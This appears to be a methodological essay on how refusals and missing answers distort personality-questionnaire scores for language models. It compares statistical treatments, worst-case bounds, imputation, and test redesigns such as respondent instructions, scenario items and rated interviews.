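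Answers are *missing not at random* if whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been, even after the researcher accounts for all the recorded data. Y's missing answers fit this definition if the researcher has only Y's data, because the researcher can't tell from four 4s that the other answers would have been 2s.

A researcher can rule out the simplest category by finding a pattern in the blanks, as Shao and colleagues did. Deciding between the other two is much harder, since it requires the answers that are missing. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that it is rarely credible to assume that data are missing at random outside an ideal randomised experiment. (He uses the term for blanks that are independent of the answers.)

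The reason answers are blank can make it more or less plausible that they are missing at random. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models generated answers to a questionnaire about study habits and left between 14 and 35 per cent of them blank. Only Mistral ever resumed answering after a gap, which suggests that the other models stopped partway through. Because each item's position is recorded, answers missing for this reason could well be missing at random.

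Refusals depend on an item's content, so a model may refuse an item about revenge and answer the next one about punctuality. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless groups safety refusals with slow connections and exceeded rate limits as data missing completely at random, which is hard to defend for a questionnaire.

### The usual treatments

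Researchers have several ways of dealing with blanks. The table applies them to X and Y, whose full means are both 3.0.

| Treatment | X | Y | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the remaining answers | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop the items that Y declined | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Drop Y | 3.0 | None | None |
| Fill Y's blanks with the midpoint, 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Retry until Y gives its 2s | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
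| Retry until Y gives a 3 for each | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Dropping items and successful retrying appear to do best only because of what the example assumes about the hidden answers. If Y would have answered the refused items with 4s, its full mean would be 4.0. Averaging the remaining answers would then be correct, and dropping the items would hide a real gap of one point. The researcher would see the same four 4s and four blanks in both cases, and of these treatments, only retrying uses information that could distinguish the two.

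**Averaging the remaining answers** gives the same result as filling each blank with the respondent's own mean. *The Effect of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy*, a study of tools for predicting reoffending, argues against this method because it redefines a scale according to which items are missing, so people with different blanks in effect take different tests.

This method can still work well for people. *Managing missing items in the Fagerström Test for Nicotine Dependence* compared six methods in simulations of a questionnaire about smoking, and this one did best overall. Its largest error in the mean was 0.3 per cent when 9 per cent of the data were missing and 6 per cent when 35 per cent were missing. These results suggest the method could work well for models only if their refusals are as weakly related to their answers as the blanks were in those simulations.

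Many human questionnaires limit how many items can be left blank. *Missing data considerations for patient reported outcome measures in randomized controlled trials* describes a common "half rule", which allows a score only if fewer than half the items are missing. The trial protocol *Evaluating a brief imagery-based intervention for adolescent depression* sets the limit at 20 per cent where a scale has no rule of its own. Y would get no score under either rule. With eight items, the half rule allows three blanks and the 20 per cent rule allows one. If Y had declined only three of its low items, it would have scored 3.6, and if it had declined only one, it would have scored 3.14. The stricter rule reduces the largest possible error in this example from 0.6 to 0.14. Shao and colleagues' rule requires only one valid answer, so it sets no useful limit.

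Comparing models only on items they all answered ensures that they take the same test, but the results describe only that shorter test, and each extra model can shorten it further. Researchers sometimes drop only the items that cause the most trouble, which can leave gaps in one model's answers. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, 4.30 per cent of the main trials were flagged as refusals, overwhelmingly on the two dilemmas that Huang left out. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the exception, with 121 flagged trials. In 118 of them, it discussed the question but declined to place it on a numerical scale. Of those replies, 81 concerned two dilemmas about assisted suicide, which remained in the main set.

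**Dropping models** that refuse avoids scoring them unfairly, but it also limits the comparison to models that answer, which may be unusual in other ways. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused questions. An average over the other five would leave out two of the most widely used products.

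**Filling in a value.** Scoring refused items at the midpoint, 3, changes the error from r(A − M) to r(3 − M), where r is the share of items refused, A is the average of the answered items, and M is the average the refused items would have had. This improves on averaging the remaining answers only when M is closer to 3 than to A. Models tend to score well above the midpoint on conscientiousness. If a model refused 40 per cent of the items and would have averaged 4.5 on both the answered and the refused ones, using the midpoint would lower its score to 3.9, while averaging the remaining answers would give the correct 4.5.

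*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values with two options per item, leaves refusals out of its main analysis but also includes a version that fills each blank with the most common answer to that item. If the filled-in answers came only from X, this method would give Y four 2s and the correct mean of 3.0. But it assumes that a model would have given the most common answer to any item it refused, so it makes models that refuse look more typical than they may be.

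Retrying a declined item can reveal a hidden answer, but it can also produce a number that merely satisfies the prompt. It may also work on only some items. If Y eventually answered 2 on two of the four items it had declined and kept declining the other two, it would score 20/6 = 3.33, which still leaves a third of the original error.

A program that extracts answers from replies may record an answer the model never gave. *What the Abstention Option Measures* examines a fallback rule that accepts the first A, B or C anywhere in a reply. In the worst-affected cases, the rule would have contaminated up to 91 per cent of the recorded answers, and nearly all the false answers would have been A.

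### Exclusions in two studies

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) make a rare comparison of scores before and after dropping questions. They asked ten models questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey, repeating each question 20 times and taking each model's most common answer. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how close these answers were to those of about 50,000 people. To compare the models directly, they excluded eight questions that at least one model had not answered.

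| Model | Questions answered, of 53 | Score on the full set | Score on common questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53 | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 53 | 0.614 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 53 | 0.610 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 0.607 | 0.581 |

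The full-set scores of the two Claude models cover only the questions they answered, so the exclusion barely changed them. DeepSeek V4 had answered everything, and its score fell by 0.024 because it was closer to the public on the excluded questions than on the rest. As a result, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 grew from 0.063 to 0.091. GPT-5.2 rose from ninth place to seventh, but the scores around it are so close that sampling error could explain the change. The order of the top six models stayed the same.

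Most of the excluded questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions, and four of them were among those that people most often left unanswered. The common set is therefore fairer to the models but contains less of the disagreement that researchers studying values might want to measure. Claude Opus 4.7 still refused 11.8 per cent of the requests on the common questions, so some of its "most common" answers come from fewer than 20 replies.

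In *Behavioral Coherence*, by Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, refusals removed whole simulated respondents rather than individual questions. The researchers asked models to complete a questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 invented women, three times each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the whole questionnaire at least once for 107 of the women and all three times for 17. The researchers left out those 17 and analysed the model's answers for the other 610.

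Llama refused more often for women who were aged 15 to 18, had not finished high school, were very religious or belonged to the "Other" category of race and ethnicity. All five models in the main analysis gave very religious women higher scores for self-judgement, so losing such women probably made Llama's average for self-judgement slightly too low. The error must be small, because only 17 of the 627 women (2.7 per cent) were missing, and on a scale with a maximum of 4 their scores could change the overall mean by at most 0.11.

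Missing answers could affect the results for a small subgroup much more. If ten of the 17 came from a group of 40, that group would have lost a quarter of its members, and the possible range for its mean would be about nine times as wide. But unlike researchers who study models' own personalities, Sharma and colleagues knew the age, schooling and religion of every woman whose answers were missing, and their regressions adjusted for those characteristics.

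### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who knows nothing about the missing answers can still calculate how far they could move the score. On a scale from 1 to 5, the lowest possible full mean assumes that every missing answer is a 1, and the highest assumes that every one is a 5:

(1 − r)A + r ≤ F ≤ (1 − r)A + 5r

The distance between these limits is 4r. For Y, with r = 0.5 and A = 4.0, the limits are 2.5 and 4.5. X's mean of 3.0 falls between them, so the data cannot show which model scores higher.

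Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, for surveys and policy research starting in 1989. For an outcome scored 0 or 1, the range is as wide as the share of missing data.

DeepSeek-V3.2's non-answer rate of 37.81 per cent would give a range of 1.51 points, more than a third of the scale. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's rate of 1.94 per cent would give a range of 0.08 points. These pooled rates only illustrate the calculation, because the range for a trait depends on the non-answer rate for its own items. Shao and colleagues' scoring rule allows a score from as few as one answer out of ten, which would give a range of 3.6 of the 4 points available.

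A pooled rate of missing answers can greatly understate how much an individual model's score could vary. Across the 20 models in Didenko and colleagues' English test, only 1.79 per cent of responses were unusable, mostly because they were blank or unreadable. But YandexGPT gave no usable answer to 11 of 225 items, or 4.9 per cent, so its score, a proportion between 0 and 1, could vary by 0.049. On a closely related measure, the share of second options chosen, T-Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GigaChat-2-Pro were all within 0.02 of YandexGPT, so its rank among them depends on the missing answers.

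Repeating the questionnaire with the same model would not narrow the range if the model kept refusing the same items. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the general point that a larger sample does not remove such problems, and that only better data, such as data with fewer blanks, can reduce them.

Critics usually complain that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similar analysis for surveys in 1954 but later dismissed it for this reason. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such bounds on the effect of a treatment often include zero. Similarly, the ranges for two models' personality scores can overlap, so either could have the higher score. If one model answers every item and scores 3.0, a model that refuses 10 per cent needs a published score above 3.22 to be certainly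 higher, and one that refuses 37.81 per cent needs a score above 4.22.

Researchers can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but this makes the result less credible. For example, they can assume that a trait is the same under two conditions, so that the full mean must lie within both ranges. Kimi-K2 left 34.06 per cent of items blank in English and 6.45 per cent in Chinese, which would give ranges 1.36 and 0.26 points wide. If its trait level did not depend on the language, its full mean would have to lie where the two ranges overlap, which is an interval at most 0.26 points wide. But Shao and colleagues found that switching language changed the models' profiles, so this assumption is doubtful.

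It may be more useful to calculate how far the missing answers would have to differ from the given ones to reverse a ranking. Suppose a model with refusal rate r leads by 0.3 points over another that answered everything. The lead disappears if the refused items would have averaged 0.3/r points below the answered ones. At a refusal rate of 10 per cent, that means 3 points lower, which is hardly believable. At 37.81 per cent, 0.79 points would be enough. The calculation needs only the scores and the refusal rates, and readers can judge whether the resulting difference is plausible.

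### Multiple imputation and models of answering

Multiple imputation fills each blank several times with plausible values, which a statistical model predicts from the available answers. The researcher calculates the score for each completed data set and averages the results. The variation between them shows how uncertain the filled-in values are. With m completed data sets, the total variance of the final score is

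T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where W is the average variance within the data sets and B is the variance between their scores.

Suppose five imputations for Y, based on the answers of X and similar models, give means of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. The average is 3.0 and B is 0.005, which contributes a standard error of about 0.08. The worst-case bounds for the same data run from 2.5 to 4.5. Nearly all the extra precision comes from assuming Y would have answered as the other models did.

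*Missing data considerations for patient reported outcome measures in randomized controlled trials* found that imputing single items generally worked well for human questionnaires, but risked showing false differences between groups when answers to simple questionnaires were missing not at random. Comparisons between models would carry the same risk and have much less data. A survey may have thousands of respondents, while Shao and colleagues had nine models. Running each model five times provides more answers but does not show how other models would behave.

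Researchers can also use language models to impute missing answers. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attempts to do this for human surveys and argues that a good method must preserve the distribution of answers and reflect the uncertainty caused by missing data, as well as predict individual answers accurately. Using one language model to guess the answers another refused to give would require at least the same checks.

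Another approach uses a statistical model to estimate both how likely each language model is to answer each item and its trait level. The two are linked, so language models that refuse more often can have systematically higher or lower trait levels. In principle, this can handle answers that are missing not at random. But the refused answers are never observed, so estimating the link depends on the assumed form of the equations, or on something that changes how likely a model is to answer without changing its answers. Offering N/A in a randomly chosen half of the requests might work, provided that the option did not also change the numbers models gave.

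With nine models, a researcher would have to estimate the link between willingness to answer and trait level from nine data points. The software may also fail. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* reports that mirt, an established program for analysing tests, repeatedly produced no estimates in simulations with answers missing not at random.

Researchers could test any of these corrections by deleting answers they already have. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) did this with 189 people's answers about preparing for disasters. It removed some at random, some more often for low-income and minority respondents, and some more often for people who were poorly prepared, then compared methods of restoring them. For personality questionnaires, researchers could delete from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's nearly complete answers the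 items that DeepSeek-V3.2 left blank. The change in Flash-Lite's scores would show how much distortion that pattern of refusals can cause, and a good correction should undo it. The test would identify corrections that fail to do so, though it would not show how DeepSeek would have answered the items it left blank.

### If a refused item has no answer

All these calculations assume that M exists, which requires that the model would have given a meaningful answer to each item it refused. This may be false for an item such as "Leave my belongings around". A survey that asks people how long they commute is not missing data for those who work at home, because they have no commute to report. Similarly, if a model has no belongings, its blank is not missing data, and there is no full mean from which its published score could differ.

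If a language model has no underlying answer to the items it refuses, imputing an answer or filling in the midpoint would supply a value for something that does not exist. Worst-case bounds would give the possible values of a meaningless average. A statistical model of answering could still estimate willingness to answer, but there would be no hidden answers for it to infer.

Comparing models on the items they all answered is valid because the conclusion covers only those items. Researchers can also exclude items whose content doesn't apply to an AI, as long as they choose those items before seeing which models refused them. Averaging the items a model did answer accurately describes that model's answers, but it isn't a fair way to compare models, because their scores come from different items.

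The objection is much weaker for items about observable behaviour, such as "You are talkative". For many items, the model would also give a number if the prompt demanded one. A researcher who wants that number can define M as the answer to the stricter prompt, but can then usually get it by asking the model instead of imputing it.

Researchers scoring a mixed questionnaire should therefore separate items that do not apply to an AI from applicable items that a model declined. Suppose a model declines three of ten items, and independent judges had already decided that two of them do not apply to an AI. Treating all three as missing gives a worst-case range of 1.2 points. Removing the two inapplicable items for every model leaves one blank among eight items and reduces the range to 0.5 points.

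Refusals are worth reporting under either view. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) compares seven ways of measuring bias in models' writing, but filters out refusals first. A model could therefore refuse requests about one social group far more often than requests about another without changing any of the seven scores. Personality profiles that report only trait means also miss such differences. Publishing each trait's refusal rate next to its mean would require no assumption about missing answers, and would show readers which scores are based on only a few items.

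## Changing the test so that models answer

Researchers can change the test so that models answer more items, instead of correcting scores for missing answers. They can demand a number or retry an item without changing its wording. They can also give the model a role to answer in, replace the item with a different kind of question, or let the model answer in its own words and have a rater convert the answer to a number. These last three changes can also affect what the score measures.

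### Answering as a survey participant

In their respondent instruction, Xie and colleagues ask the model for its genuine feelings as a survey participant. They deliberately kept this role minimal because a detailed character would bring its own personality to the test. The table shows how much the instruction raised each model's share of valid replies on the full 777-item battery.

| Model | Valid replies without it | Valid replies with it | Gain (points) |
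|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.52% | 97.70% | 41.18 |
| GPT-4o | 63.71% | 92.22% | 28.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.94% | 77.91% | 27.97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.26% | 96.33% | 9.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.59% | 92.09% | 7.50 |
| GLM-4-plus | 78.71% | 86.12% | 7.41 |
| Average | 70.12% | 90.40% | 20.28 |

With the instruction, the share of invalid replies fell from 29.88 to 9.60 per cent, and GPT-4 went from the second-lowest rate of valid replies to the highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave invalid replies to 22 per cent of the items, which left a worst-case range of 0.88 points on a five-point scale, compared with 2.0 points without the instruction.

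### How far the instruction moved the scores

An instruction that persuades models to answer could also change the answers. To check, Xie and colleagues calculated a bias for each of the 112 subscales in their battery:

bias = Σ (score with the instruction − score without it) / (N × maximum score) × 100%

The sum covers the N items that received valid replies both with and without the instruction. Suppose a subscale has eight items rated from 1 to 5, and a model gives valid replies to six of them in both conditions. If the instruction raises two of those six answers by one point each, the bias is 2/(6 × 5), or 6.7 per cent.

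The upward biases averaged 3.3 per cent and the downward ones 2.1 per cent, or about 0.17 and 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The bias was below 4 per cent on 86 of the 112 subscales. Prompts borrowed from research on bypassing safety training shifted the scores more, by an average of 9.8 per cent upwards and 6.9 per cent downwards.

Xie and colleagues consider the smaller shifts reasonable, because people's scores also vary between sittings and models' replies can vary even at a temperature of zero. They ran the experiment five times, so they could have compared the shifts with the variation between runs, but they did not report doing so.

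The formula also slightly understates the shifts, because it divides by five when an answer on a scale from 1 to 5 can move by at most four points. Opposite changes also cancel out. If the instruction raised three answers by a point and lowered three others by a point, the bias would be zero. That would correctly reflect the unchanged trait score, but it would hide the changes to all six answers.

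More seriously, the formula leaves out the answers that the instruction was meant to obtain, because if a model declined an item without the instruction, there is no earlier answer to compare with the new one. On average, 90.40 per cent of replies were valid with the instruction, and at most 70.12 per cent could also have been valid without it. The bias calculation therefore left out at least 22 per cent of the valid answers, and at least 42 per cent for GPT-4.

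Suppose a model gives the same answers to six of eight items with and without the instruction, and those answers average 3.5. With the instruction, it also answers the other two items, both with a 1. The bias is zero, but the trait score falls from 3.5 to 23/8, or 2.88. The lower score may be better because it covers the whole subscale, but the bias calculation doesn't test that. It shows that the instruction barely changed the answers models already gave without it.

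Researchers could check the new answers by requiring a number for each item the model had declined, without mentioning a survey, and comparing it with the number the model gave in the role of a respondent. Agreement would suggest that the answer did not depend on the role.

### Who the participant is

When given the instruction, a model may claim strong empathy on an item that it would otherwise decline on the grounds that it has no feelings. These statements conflict if both are about the model. The model may instead be describing an imagined person, because psychological surveys are usually given to people and asking for genuine feelings implies that the respondent has some, even though the instruction does not say that the respondent is human.

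Xie and colleagues' comparison of languages gives this reading some support. They translated the questionnaires and the instruction into seven other languages and compared the scores with those in English. The largest difference was on a subscale about God's love, from a questionnaire on what people base their self-worth on. The Arabic score was higher by 20.2 per cent of the maximum. A model imagining an Arabic-speaking participant might well answer that way, whereas it is hard to see why an AI's own self-worth would depend more on God's love in Arabic than in English.

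Xie and colleagues attribute such differences to the training text in each language, which is compatible with this explanation. But the answers in each language did not seem to fit one consistent person. In Russian, extraversion was 8.2 per cent higher than in English on the Eysenck questionnaire, an older personality test, but only 0.8 per cent higher on the BFI. A more outgoing Russian-speaking participant should have scored noticeably higher on both. No BFI trait differed from its English score by more than 4.5 per cent in any language.

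A few items about biographical facts, such as "I slept badly last week" or "I have a brother", would test the idea more directly. A model that agreed with them would be answering as an imagined person, and its answers to items about worry or parties would probably describe that person too. An audit based on those answers would then describe a persona that the chatbot's users don't encounter.

### From a self-description to a situation

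Lee and colleagues' test, TRAIT, replaces self-description entirely with scenarios. One scenario is based on the BFI item "I'm outgoing and sociable".

GPT-4 first rewrote the item as a narrower description, a preference for sociable hobbies over quiet, solitary ones. It then devised a situation in which that preference matters. Someone walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful, and they ask, "What should I do?" Finally, it wrote four options:

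- Start walking alone (low extraversion).
- Keep the walks social (high).
- Take up a new hobby that is quiet and solitary (low).
- Invite a new friend to a mindfulness class (high).

The full test is based on the 71 items of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, which GPT-4 expanded into 1,600 descriptions. For each description, a program drew 20 random situations from ATOMIC10×, a database with 6.45 million entries about everyday events and how people respond to them. GPT-4 then picked the five most relevant situations and wrote a scenario for each, for a total of 8,000.

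A model's trait score is the percentage of scenarios in which it chooses one of the two "high" options. GPT-4 scored about 35 on extraversion, so it chose a sociable option in roughly a third of the scenarios. There is no midpoint, so a model cannot choose a neutral 3.

To check the labels, Lee and colleagues asked two people to judge whether the options in a sample of 200 items showed a high or low level of the trait. Their judgements matched the labels 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper calls the judges psychological professionals, though its appendix describes them as graduate students with a background in psychology. The result suggests that GPT-4 labelled the options well, but it does not show that a model's choice between them reveals a trait of the model.

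When the eight older models could reply freely, they refused 3.1 per cent of the Big Five scenarios and 3.3 per cent of the Dark Triad ones, compared with about half of the items on the human questionnaires. In multiple choice, they refused 0.0 per cent of both kinds of scenario.

In the detailed results, the remaining refusals all came from one of the three prompt templates, and two models, Mistral-7B-sft and Tulu2-7B-DPO, produced almost three-quarters of them. With that template, Mistral-7B-sft refused 28.6 per cent of the scenarios. The published trait scores do not reflect these refusals, because Lee and colleagues took the scores from option probabilities.

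### Advice to a user

Models may answer the scenarios so readily because the scenarios look like ordinary requests for help. The "I" in "What should I do?" refers to a user with a problem. The model can answer without claiming a hobby, a friend or a mood of its own, so it doesn't need to explain that it is an AI.

But a recommendation may reveal little about the adviser's personality. A shy person can sensibly tell a lonely friend to go to a party. In the walking example, a very sociable adviser might recommend solo walks because the user wants some peace.

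Lee and colleagues print GPT-4's answers to five scenarios that share one description, about over-enthusiasm crowding out caution. In one, the user has an invitation to an exclusive show and a crucial project deadline the next day. GPT-4 recommended staying home to work on the project. This answer counts towards low extraversion, although a conscientious adviser would recommend the same. GPT-4 chose a sociable option in only one of the five scenarios, where it recommended a dating event to a lonely user.

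The models' choices depended heavily on the scenario. Across eight models, 53.1 per cent of the extraversion descriptions produced a three-to-two split between high and low options, and 13.9 per cent produced the same level in all five scenarios. A model that picked a sociable option at random 40 per cent of the time, whatever the description, would split three to two on 58 per cent of the descriptions and choose the same level every time on 9 per cent. The real models were therefore only slightly more consistent within a description than this random chooser. On narcissism, they chose the same level in all five scenarios much more often, for 61.2 per cent of the descriptions, but a model that rejected narcissistic options at random nine times in ten would do so for 59 per cent.

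Lee and colleagues see this dependence on the situation as natural, since people also behave differently in different settings. They define personality as an observable pattern in a model's output rather than an inner cause, and a tendency to recommend quiet evenings fits that definition. This tendency may even be more useful to know than a self-rating, because users often ask chatbots for advice. But the score then measures the advice a model gives, so a researcher who wants to know how talkative or forgiving the model is in conversation would need a different test.

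### Interviews with role-played characters

Another way to get answers is to interview the model and have a rater score what it writes. *InCharacter* (2024), by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, used psychological interviews to study role-playing agents, which are models set up to speak as a particular character.

*Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) shows how a rater can turn such an interview into a score. The character first answers a question in its own words. The rater then receives the answer with a question of the form "Am I (the character) talkative?" and gives a number. The scale runs from 1 (very much so) to 7 (not at all) for a test of Jungian personality types, and has five points for the BFI. If an innkeeper character replied that she chats with every guest at breakfast, a rater could easily place her near the talkative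 end, even though she hadn't chosen an option.

A model answering as a character has less reason to decline questions about its past, friends or moods, because the character has them even if an AI doesn't. The score then describes the character. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of research on role-playing agents, covers the use of personality scales to check whether an agent's traits match those of its character. A high neuroticism score for a model playing a nervous detective suggests that it plays the part well, but doesn't show how the model behaves without the role.

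*Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) chose interviews over self-report scales because an agent's self-ratings can conflict with its actual personality. Interviews could have the same advantage for a model without a character. But if the interviewer asked about the model's own moods and friends, the model would have the same reasons to decline as it did with the original questionnaire.

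### Rating what a model writes about itself

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LMLPA*, applied the idea to models' own personalities. They reworded the 44 BFI items as open questions about language. For example, the item "is depressed, blue" became a question about how far the model generates text expressing sadness, hopelessness or low energy. The model must answer in one sentence that includes "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" and gives a reason. GPT-4-Turbo is given the answer and the trait it concerns, and rates the answer from 1 to 5. The trait score is the mean of these ratings. The final version has 40 questions, because four fitted the statistical analysis poorly.

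The rater is needed because the frequency word can mislead. When asked to what extent it produces disrespectful text, GPT-4-Turbo answered once that it never does and once that it always strives to be respectful. A program that converted "never" and "always" straight into numbers would have recorded these similar answers as opposites.

GPT-4-Turbo's ratings agreed well with those of three human raters, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.88. But all three had advised Zheng and colleagues on the wording of the questions, and raters new to the test might agree less with GPT-4-Turbo's ratings.

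Zheng and colleagues also report that their method is much less sensitive to the order of the options than the ordinary BFI. They measured this with Cohen's weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they reversed the BFI's rating scale, GPT-4-Turbo changed 16 of its 44 self-ratings, and kappa was 0.401. With their method, six ratings changed and kappa was 0.877.

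That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because 0.877 comes from reversing the scale that the rater used and so measures how stable the ratings were. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues reversed the frequency words in the prompt to the model being tested, which is closer to what they did with the BFI. Kappa was then 0.730 (95 per cent interval 0.554 to 0.905). This is still higher than 0.401 (0.175 to 0.626), but the two intervals overlap slightly.

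Zheng and colleagues report no refusal rate. They analysed 44 answers to 44 questions, which suggests that GPT-4-Turbo did not decline any outright. But their method could not have recorded a refusal, because the rater's instructions allow only a number from 1 to 5. If a model replied that it never shows low confidence because an AI has no emotions, the rater would probably score it as emotionally stable, whereas Xie and colleagues' judge might discard the same reply as invalid. A sixth category for replies that do not answer the question would keep the rater from counting a denial of feelings as evidence of a calm temperament.

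The method also still relies on self-report, even though the questions concern language. The rater scores what the model claims about its writing without seeing any of it. When asked about artistic topics, GPT-4-Turbo replied that it often shows a limited range because it feels more comfortable with what it knows. Giving the model a low openness rating for this reply assumes the claim is true. Asking the model for ten poems and rating their variety would test the claim. The reply also mentions feeling comfortable, although the rewording was supposed to remove the need for models to report feelings.

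Zheng and colleagues' main checks also relied on invented people. They gave GPT-4-Turbo 250 prompts that each combined a short biography, such as that of a farmer who had lost an arm, with an assigned level of a trait. In another test, with three models, the measured scores generally rose with the assigned level, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's neuroticism score fell to about 2 when the prompt assigned the highest level. These results show that the scores respond when a model takes on a personality, but they are weaker evidence about the scores of a model that hasn't been assigned one.

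### Refusals and the meaning of the score

The rates below come from different models and use different counting rules. For the scenario items, "before" means the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, and "after" means the Big Five and Dark Triad scenarios.

| Remedy | Before | After | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent instruction (Xie and colleagues) | 29.88% invalid | 9.60% invalid | The model answering as a survey participant, possibly an imagined person |
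| Scenario items, open-ended (Lee and colleagues) | 53.9% and 45.7% refused | 3.1% and 3.3% refused | The advice the model gives to a user |
| Scenario items, multiple choice (Lee and colleagues) | 30.8% and 27.7% refused | 0.0% refused for both | The advice the model picks from four options |
| Rated free answers (Zheng and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | What the model claims about its own writing |

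## Whether a fully answered questionnaire is a valid measure

Lee and colleagues judge personality tests by content validity, internal validity, reliability and refusal rate. Their scenario test, TRAIT, does better overall than the questionnaires they compare it with. They have good reason to count refusals against a test, since unanswered items can distort a ranking of models. But a model can answer every item and still get a score that has little to do with the trait it is meant to measure.

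A refusal rate does not establish either kind of validity that a test needs. The items must suit the respondent and cover the trait (content validity), and the score must reflect the trait the test is named after (construct validity).

### The evidence for TRAIT

Lee and colleagues measured content validity by having GPT-4 label the facet of the trait that each item addresses, then calculating how evenly the items were spread across facets. TRAIT's Big Five scenarios scored 71.9, against 61.1 for Anthropic-Eval. This is evidence of good coverage, but it does not show whether the items suit a language model, which is the part of content validity that bears on refusals.

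To test internal validity, they told each model to be high or low on a trait and checked whether its score moved the right way. It did in 77.5 per cent of cases on TRAIT's Big Five scenarios, 45.0 per cent on the BFI and 40.0 per cent on the IPIP-NEO. Eight models and five traits would give 40 cases, or 31 successes for TRAIT and 18 for the BFI. The gap was larger on the Dark Triad, where the success rate was 83.3 per cent for TRAIT and 33.3 per cent for the Short Dark Triad.

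TRAIT's scores change when a model is told to change its personality, as a valid test's should. But the result shows only that models can recognise the sociable option when told to be sociable. A shy person told to act outgoing could raise their extraversion score in the same way. Refusals may also have lowered the human questionnaires' internal validity, because a model that refuses an item under both instructions can't change its score on that item. If so, TRAIT's high internal validity is partly a result of its low refusal rate.

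TRAIT's advantage in reliability is smaller. On average, 29.8 per cent of answers to its Big Five scenarios changed when the researchers altered the prompt, the order of the options or the wording, compared with 40.7 per cent on the BFI. Rewording alone changed slightly more answers on TRAIT than on the BFI (24.5 against 22.9 per cent).

### Items that do not fit a language model

Zierahn and colleagues, who found little variation between the 244 models they tested, first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories when the respondent is a language model. Lee and colleagues' measure does not cover this. The original human items had insufficient content validity, but items adapted for language models could reach a sufficient level.

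Some refusals may be correct. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares giving human tests to AI with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. A monitor that displayed an error would be better, and a model that declines to rate "I like to go to parties" is arguably doing the equivalent.

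A test designer can lower the refusal rate by writing items that fit the model or by making refusal impossible. Only the first improves content validity, and the refusal rate doesn't show which was used. Some refusals are also mistaken, since models have declined items such as "You are talkative" that could clearly apply to them.

Using items that fit was not enough to make the questionnaire a valid measure. Zierahn and colleagues found little variation between models even though they used the inventory with the best content validity. Four of the five traits also had correlations of at least 0.92 with one another. At 0.92, a model's score on one trait accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in another, so the test was hardly measuring separate traits. One possible cause is a general tendency to give the flattering answer. Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions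 suggested that alignment training moves scores towards socially desirable traits.

### A bias towards one end of the scale

A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will also complete the questionnaire. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from such habits. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The open models could produce only valid options, so they could not refuse.

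The method relies on reverse-worded items. Let θ be a respondent's trait level and b its bias, positive for a respondent that leans towards agreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expected raw averages are

forward-worded items: θ + b

reverse-worded items: (6 − θ) + b

A higher trait level raises the first average and lowers the second, while a higher bias raises both. The two averages will therefore be negatively correlated across respondents if they differ mainly in their traits, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias.

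Across the five traits, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. The share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation, which gives 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number to every item lowers the models' correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, but the share due to bias is still roughly 78 to 87 per cent.

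The bias was weaker but still present in the proprietary models, and Meyer and colleagues found substantial instability even in the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so a general eagerness to please does not explain the bias.

These percentages describe differences in how models respond, and a trait score can be less affected than they suggest. If p is the share of reverse-worded items, the equations above imply a score, after reversing, of

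θ + (1 − 2p)b

The bias cancels when p is 0.5. On the BFI's extraversion scale, where p is 3/8, a quarter of it remains. Two models with the same trait level of 3.0 but biases of +0.8 and −0.8 would therefore score 3.2 and 2.8, a difference due entirely to bias.

Refusals can make this worse. If the first model declined the three reverse-worded items, its score would rise from 3.2 to 3.8, because no items would be left to offset its bias. A study that reports blanks could therefore count them separately for forward- and reverse-worded items.

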